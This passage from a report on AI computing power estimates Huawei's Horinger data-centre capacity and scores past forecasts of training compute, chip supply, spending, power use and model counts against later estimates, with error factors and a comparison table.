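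Epoch AI judges whether a building is running by looking in images for the blur of moving cooling fans, and in one case for parked cars. It then estimates the building's power from its cooling equipment, and the number of chips from the power. The images can't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers the type from company statements and from what Huawei had available at the time. It expects a fourth building to open in December 2026 and bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents. A fifth, due in early 2028, has a reported capacity of 100,000 Ascends. Epoch AI assumes that these will be 950DTs, each equivalent to half an H100, and that the racks will be 76% full, the local average. The fifth building would then add 38,000 H100-equivalents and bring the site to about 141,000.

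Horinger holds less than a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 alone, so it can't show whether Huawei made 400,000 or 800,000 chips in 2025. The rest could be in sites that nobody has counted. Horinger is better evidence of the chips' quality. Its servers use 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while the worldwide average at the end of 2025 was about 1.5 kilowatts even with cooling included. China can build power stations to supply the extra electricity, but it also needs more chips to do the same work, and Huawei is short of chips.

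## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Several forecasts of AI computing power have now reached their target dates and can be checked against later data. They were fairly accurate for chip price-performance and the world's total supply of chips, less accurate for individual companies, and least accurate when analysts extrapolated from a short period of very fast growth.

### How to score a forecast

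The scorer starts by fixing what the forecaster predicted and for which date. This takes some care. "The world's AI computing power at the end of 2025" could mean the chips sold by then or the chips running, and these differ by several million H100-equivalents. The size of the error is best expressed as a ratio:

error factor = the larger of forecast and outcome ÷ the smaller

The factor alone doesn't tell a policymaker how early or late the forecast was. That depends on how fast the quantity was growing:

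error in months = 12 × ln(error factor) ÷ ln(growth factor per year)

If a forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, its dates are off by 4.4 months when the quantity triples every year, but by more than 14 months when it grows by a factor of 1.4 every year. The dates are too early if the forecast is too high and too late if it is too low.

When a forecast includes an interval, the scorer also checks whether it contained the outcome. One hit proves little, because a wide enough interval will contain almost any outcome. Over many forecasts, 90% intervals should miss about one time in ten. Most of the forecasts below have no interval.

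### Forecasts made between 2018 and 2022

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 11.5-fold a year since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI was describing past growth, but extending its trend over the seven years to mid-2025 implies growth by a factor of about 27 million. At the 4.2-fold a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2018, training compute grew by a factor of about 23,000. The extended trend was therefore too high by a factor of about 1,200, or nearly five years of growth at Epoch AI's rate.

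Part of the reason is that the data ended with outliers, DeepMind's Go-playing programs, which were the highest points. Much of the earlier growth came from researchers moving from one or two GPUs to hundreds, which was cheap at the time but became much harder to repeat.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET examined the same trend in a 2022 paper, also called *AI and Compute*, and argued that it couldn't last, largely because of cost. If training compute grows 11.5 times a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the cost of the largest run grows about eightfold a year. At that rate, the cost would rise from $10 million to about $25 trillion in seven years, as much as the whole US economy produces in a year.

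Lohn and Musser were right that the growth trend in training compute would break, but it had already broken when they wrote. Their conclusion that developers couldn't keep relying mainly on more compute has held up less well. Cost slowed the growth of training compute but didn't stop it. The cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 each year, and Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 had a little over two years earlier.

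For the 2020 report on AI timelines often called Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra had to forecast both spending on compute and how much compute a dollar buys. Cotra assumed that compute per dollar would double every 2.5 years, a fourfold gain from 2020 to 2025. Del Sozzo et al. measured growth of 41% a year, which gives a gain of about 5.6-fold over the same period. Cotra's assumption was therefore too low by a factor of 1.4, or about a year of growth at the measured rate.

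Cotra assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025, and that this amount would then double every two years. Grok 4 cost around $500 million, so the assumption was too high by a factor of two, or about seven months of growth at the recent rate of 3.5 times a year. The two errors partly cancel, so the implied compute of the largest run was only about 1.4 times too high. But if costs have kept rising by a factor of 3.5 a year since Grok 4, they passed Cotra's assumed spending in spring 2026.

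*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox and finds that Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. A reader's comment on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the post as saying that Cotra was close on spending and compute per dollar, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they improved by about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7 times and 243 times, an error of about 65-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks like that one than on hard ones.

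Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest between experts and people with a record of accurate predictions, also answered questions about the largest AI training runs. Most of their answers can't be scored yet because the questions extend to 2030 and 2050.

### AI 2027's forecast of chip supply

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* put the world's stock of AI chips at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million by then. Dean calculated the stock by adding up production, so the number sold is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.1, or about one month of growth at that year's rate. Compared with the 12 to 16 million that were probably running, it was too high by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, or one to four months of growth.

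The units differ slightly because Dean converts chips by TPP and Epoch AI by 8-bit speed. Nvidia's B300 counts for more in Dean's units because its 4-bit arithmetic is fast. If B300s made up a quarter of the stock, Epoch AI's 20 million would be nearly 23 million in Dean's units, and the forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.1.

The forecast came so close partly because two errors cancelled. Dean thought the world had 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, which implies that it started the year at only 6.7 million. By that estimate, Dean's starting point was about 27% too high, while the forecast of 2.1-fold growth for the year was much too low.

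The estimate for Google probably explains much of the high starting point. Dean estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and that other makers, mostly Google, added 0.8 million. Epoch AI's quarterly data add up to 1.1 million for Nvidia but only about 0.2 million for Google.

The growth error seems to come from Dean's allowance for manufacturing difficulty. Without it, the forecast implies that computing power grows by a factor of 2.7 a year. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024. The exact match is partly luck, but manufacturing difficulty clearly slowed production less than Dean allowed for.

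Dean's next forecast is 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The growth that Epoch AI reports implies about 31 million by the middle of the year, while Dean's path gives about 27 million. If the stock keeps growing 2.6 times a year, it will pass 40 million around October and end the year at about 50 million. The forecast would then be too low by a factor of 1.25, or almost three months of growth. These are projections from mid-2026, so the result could still change.

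The forecasts of power and money look less accurate. Dean expected the world's AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The chips sold by then would need 24 or 30 gigawatts at full load, depending on which of Epoch AI's two methods is used to account for servers and cooling. Dean didn't expect demand to reach 29 gigawatts until the end of 2026. The forecast number of H100-equivalents was nearly right, so the error must come from the power each one needs. Dean's totals imply about 0.8 kilowatts each, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for Epoch AI's. A grid planner who relied on the power forecast would have been 8 to 12 months behind, even though the forecast of computing power was only a month off.

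Dean also expected AI data-centre spending of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. Spending may be almost a year ahead of Dean's forecast, although when spending is rising, the annual rate late in a year is higher than the year's total.

### Who would have the chips

Dean also forecast purchases by individual companies. The table shows these purchases added to each company's estimated holdings at the end of 2024. For OpenAI, which mostly rents its chips, the table instead uses the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Dean expected for the leading AI company.

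| Company | Forecast for end of 2025, millions of H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's estimate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 | about 5 | 1.25 too low |
| Meta | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 too high |
| OpenAI | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 too low |
| xAI | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 too high |

The error for xAI is by far the largest. The company announced that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, which Dean converted into 1.3 million H100-equivalents. By the end of the year, xAI's two data centres in Memphis held about 550,000, and its total was probably 600,000 to 700,000. Some chips may have been bought but not yet installed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Such announcements are better treated as upper limits than as forecasts.

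The OpenAI row follows the same pattern as the world total. Dean put OpenAI at 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI puts it at 386,000. OpenAI's computing power then grew faster than Dean expected, so the two estimates for 2025 are nearly equal.

Dean's broader forecast, that the industry would become more concentrated, looks right so far. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. But Dean expected Google's share to fall from 21% to 18% by the end of 2027, and at the end of 2025 it was about a quarter.

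### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity in the scenario moved relative to the prediction. Overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, but compute growth was mostly on pace.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the scores. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because the seven about compute did well. AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it considers compute less central to tracking AI progress. This choice made its own result look worse, even though graders who assess their own work have a reason to be generous.

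The other results help explain why accurate forecasts of hardware don't guarantee accurate forecasts of AI. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty about AI timelines comes from what a given amount of compute can achieve.

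The forecast's compute predictions scored well, except possibly the one about the largest training run. AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had made a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though it called its uncertainty extremely wide. Epoch AI, however, estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and that Grok 4, released five months later, used about eight times as much. The GPT-4.5 figure is a low-precision estimate based on benchmark scores, so both groups could be wrong. Nobody can grade this part of the forecast with confidence until developers publish more.

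### The number of models above the thresholds

Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 models would be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 32 to 64, and that 7 would be above 10^26, with an interval of 3 to 11. They published in April, when Epoch AI had already counted about 30 models above the lower threshold. About two thirds of the 45 already existed, so they only had to forecast how many more developers would release in the next eight months.

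Epoch AI's list of 33 models runs to about mid-2025, and another 22 models might be above the threshold. Of the 33, 21 came out before 2025 and 12 in roughly the first half of that year. If developers kept up that pace, the total at the end of 2025 was 45, which matches the median forecast. This supports the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because nobody knows how many of the 22 uncertain models belong on the list. The 33 listed models already exceed the interval's lower end of 32, so only a final count above 64 could now prove the interval wrong.

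Some of the 33 models are doubtful too. The list includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, although Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models. It also includes Inflection-2.5, whose developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch AI counted the model anyway because it outperformed its predecessor, which reportedly used exactly 10^25 FLOP.

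There is less evidence for models above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list has two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and adding Grok 4 makes three. That is less than half the median forecast but just inside the forecast's interval. Three is a minimum, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish so little about their largest models. Epoch AI's own median projection of 10 models is further from the known count, though the same lack of published information may explain the gap.

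Even the known count has changed. Kumar and Manning reported in April 2025 that two models were above 10^26 FLOP. Claude Opus 4 can't have been one of them, because it came out in May. Epoch AI must have lowered its estimate for one of the original two, most likely GPT-4.5. Because the totals are so small, revising one estimate can change the count by a third.

### A market analyst's review of old forecasts

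Investors also pay for forecasts of chips and data centres. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviews a collection of these forecasts and finds that most were too low. Bajarin is a market analyst and wrote the review for Creative Strategies, a market research firm that sells its own forecasts.

Bajarin says correctly that only an outcome can prove an old forecast wrong, but many of the largest errors in the review are differences between an old forecast and a new one. For instance, in 2023 analysts expected a $125 billion market for AI computing chips in 2027, and the firm now expects 5.8 times as much. The actual size of the 2027 market isn't known yet, and the review gives the new forecast as $720 billion in one place and $770 billion in another.

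In a March 2023 forecast covered by the review, analysts expected developers to build 40 to 60 large models over the next 12 to 24 months and to spend an extra $10 billion to $15 billion on GPUs. Epoch AI's data imply that buyers spent about $88 billion on H100s and H200s from April 2023 to the end of 2024. They had been spending about $2.7 billion a quarter on the older A100, so the increase over that rate was nearly $70 billion, about five to seven times the forecast. The analysts had counted the chips needed to train models and missed most of the demand for running them.

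A forecast from August 2023 put the industry's advanced packaging capacity at 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 and gave a low probability that packaging would still limit chip output after 2024. Analysts now estimate about 70,000 at the end of 2025, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8, equivalent to 16 to 19 months of growth. TSMC expanded far faster than expected, but demand grew even faster, and packaging was still the main limit on chip output well into 2025.

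Total semiconductor sales were much easier to predict. A forecast from January 2024 was 2.3% too high for 2024, and actual sales in 2025 were 10.8% above the forecast for that year. A forecast can be accurate for the total and still be far off for its parts, because AI chips were taking a growing share of sales.

Analysts overestimated how quickly businesses would adopt AI. In one survey, technology chiefs expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024. Later surveys found AI in production at 30% of companies in 2024 and 39% in 2025.

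### Comparing the scores

The table lists the forecasts whose errors can be measured, including two from earlier in the report. These are Epoch AI's 2022 trend in chip price-performance and Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer trend, which is compared with Meta's Prometheus site.

| Forecast and period | Predicted | Later estimate | Error factor | Error in time | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
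| OpenAI's trend, extended from 2018 to 2025 | 27 million-fold growth in training compute | 23,000-fold | 1,200 too high | 5 years too early | Growth that couldn't be repeated |
| Cotra, price-performance, 2020 to 2025 | 4.0-fold gain | 5.6-fold | 1.4 too low | 1 year too late | Chips improved faster |
| Cotra, cost of largest run, 2020 to 2025 | $1 billion | $500 million | 2 too high | 7 months too early | Spending rose later |
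| Epoch AI, price-performance, 2022 to 2025 | 2.3-fold gain | 3.3-fold | 1.4 too low | 11 months too late | Blackwell chips broke the old trend |
| Packaging, August 2023 to end of 2025 | 25,000–30,000 wafers a month | 70,000 | 2.3–2.8 too low | 16–19 months too late | Demand for AI chips |
| Largest site, March 2025 to mid-2026 | 500,000 H100-equivalents | 760,000 | 1.5 too low | 4 months too late | Companies built faster |
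| *AI 2027*, world stock, April to December 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 1.1 too low | 1 month too late | Allowance for manufacturing difficulty |
| *AI 2027*, power, same period | 15 GW | 24–30 GW | 1.6–2.0 too low | 8–12 months too late | Power per unit of compute |
| *AI 2027*, xAI's chips, same period | 1.5 million | 0.6 million | 2.4 too high | 9 months too early | Announced spending |

Over several years, price-performance forecasts had the smallest error factor. Chip designs take years to develop, so price-performance can't change as suddenly as a company's budget. But it also grows slowly, so a small error equals about a year of growth. The forecast of total supply had the smallest error in time, partly because it covered less than nine months and the stock was growing so fast. The reliability of spending forecasts is harder to judge, because Cotra's figure was within a factor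 of two after five years, while the 2023 forecast of GPU demand was off by a factor of at least five after less than two years.

Forecasts seem to be weakest on allocation. A forecaster who knows how many chips exist still has to guess which company will get them and what it will do with them. The xAI forecast was wrong about which company would get the chips, and most forecasts would have been wrong about how OpenAI would use its chips, because it trained GPT-5 with a smaller run. This matters for compute thresholds, which depend on individual training runs and only indirectly on the world's stock of chips.

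Six of the nine forecasts in the table were too low. So were the 2023 forecasts of GPU demand, US officials' forecasts of Huawei's output, and the 1990s Stanford study's forecasts for uncontrollable computers. According to AI Futures Project, survey respondents also underpredicted leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Forecasters seem to find it hard to believe that fast growth will continue.

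These errors don't justify raising every new forecast by a fixed amount. Most of them have one cause, the investment boom that followed ChatGPT, so they are closer to one observation than to six. Forecasts made before a boom will look too low afterwards. Extending a boom can make forecasts too high, as with OpenAI's 2018 trend, which gave the largest error in the table. If spending on data centres slows in the next few years, forecasts from 2026 could turn out too high for the same reason that those from 2023 were too low.

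Nearly all the outcomes used to score the forecasts are estimates, and most come from Epoch AI, so an error in its chip sales figures would change several scores together. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the world's stock as more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) also reported. This probably covered sales only up to the autumn, because Epoch AI later put the total for the third quarter at about 16 million. Anyone who took it as the year-end total would have called Dean's forecast 20% too high. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips also extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.1 can't be distinguished from a perfect one.

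The forecasters and the scorers aren't fully independent of each other. Dean used Epoch AI's trend in chip efficiency in the forecast, and later gave Epoch AI feedback on the article with the 20 million estimate. Kumar and Manning built their method on Epoch AI's database, which also supplies the count of models. A mistake in the shared data could affect the forecast and the measured outcome in the same way, making the forecast look better than it was. None of this suggests that anyone adjusted the results.

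Few forecasts have been scored, and people who expect to do well are probably more willing to publish a scorecard. Many predictions also stay open for years. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. After two years, four of the essay's eight main predictions were still open or too early to grade. The scorecard lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the standards later.

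Errors in a growth rate compound, so a long horizon magnifies them. The annual growth factor in OpenAI's trend was 2.75 times too high, so a forecast based on it would have been 2.75 times too high after one year, 21 times after three and 1,200 times after seven.

But forecasts over shorter horizons aren't always more accurate. Cotra's five-year forecast of price-performance had a smaller error factor than Dean's nine-month forecasts of power use and xAI's chips. Over a year or two, accuracy seems to depend more on which quantity is forecast than on the horizon. Beyond about five years, even a modest error in the growth rate compounds into a large error in the forecast, and hardly any detailed forecasts of AI chips are old enough to test over that long a period.
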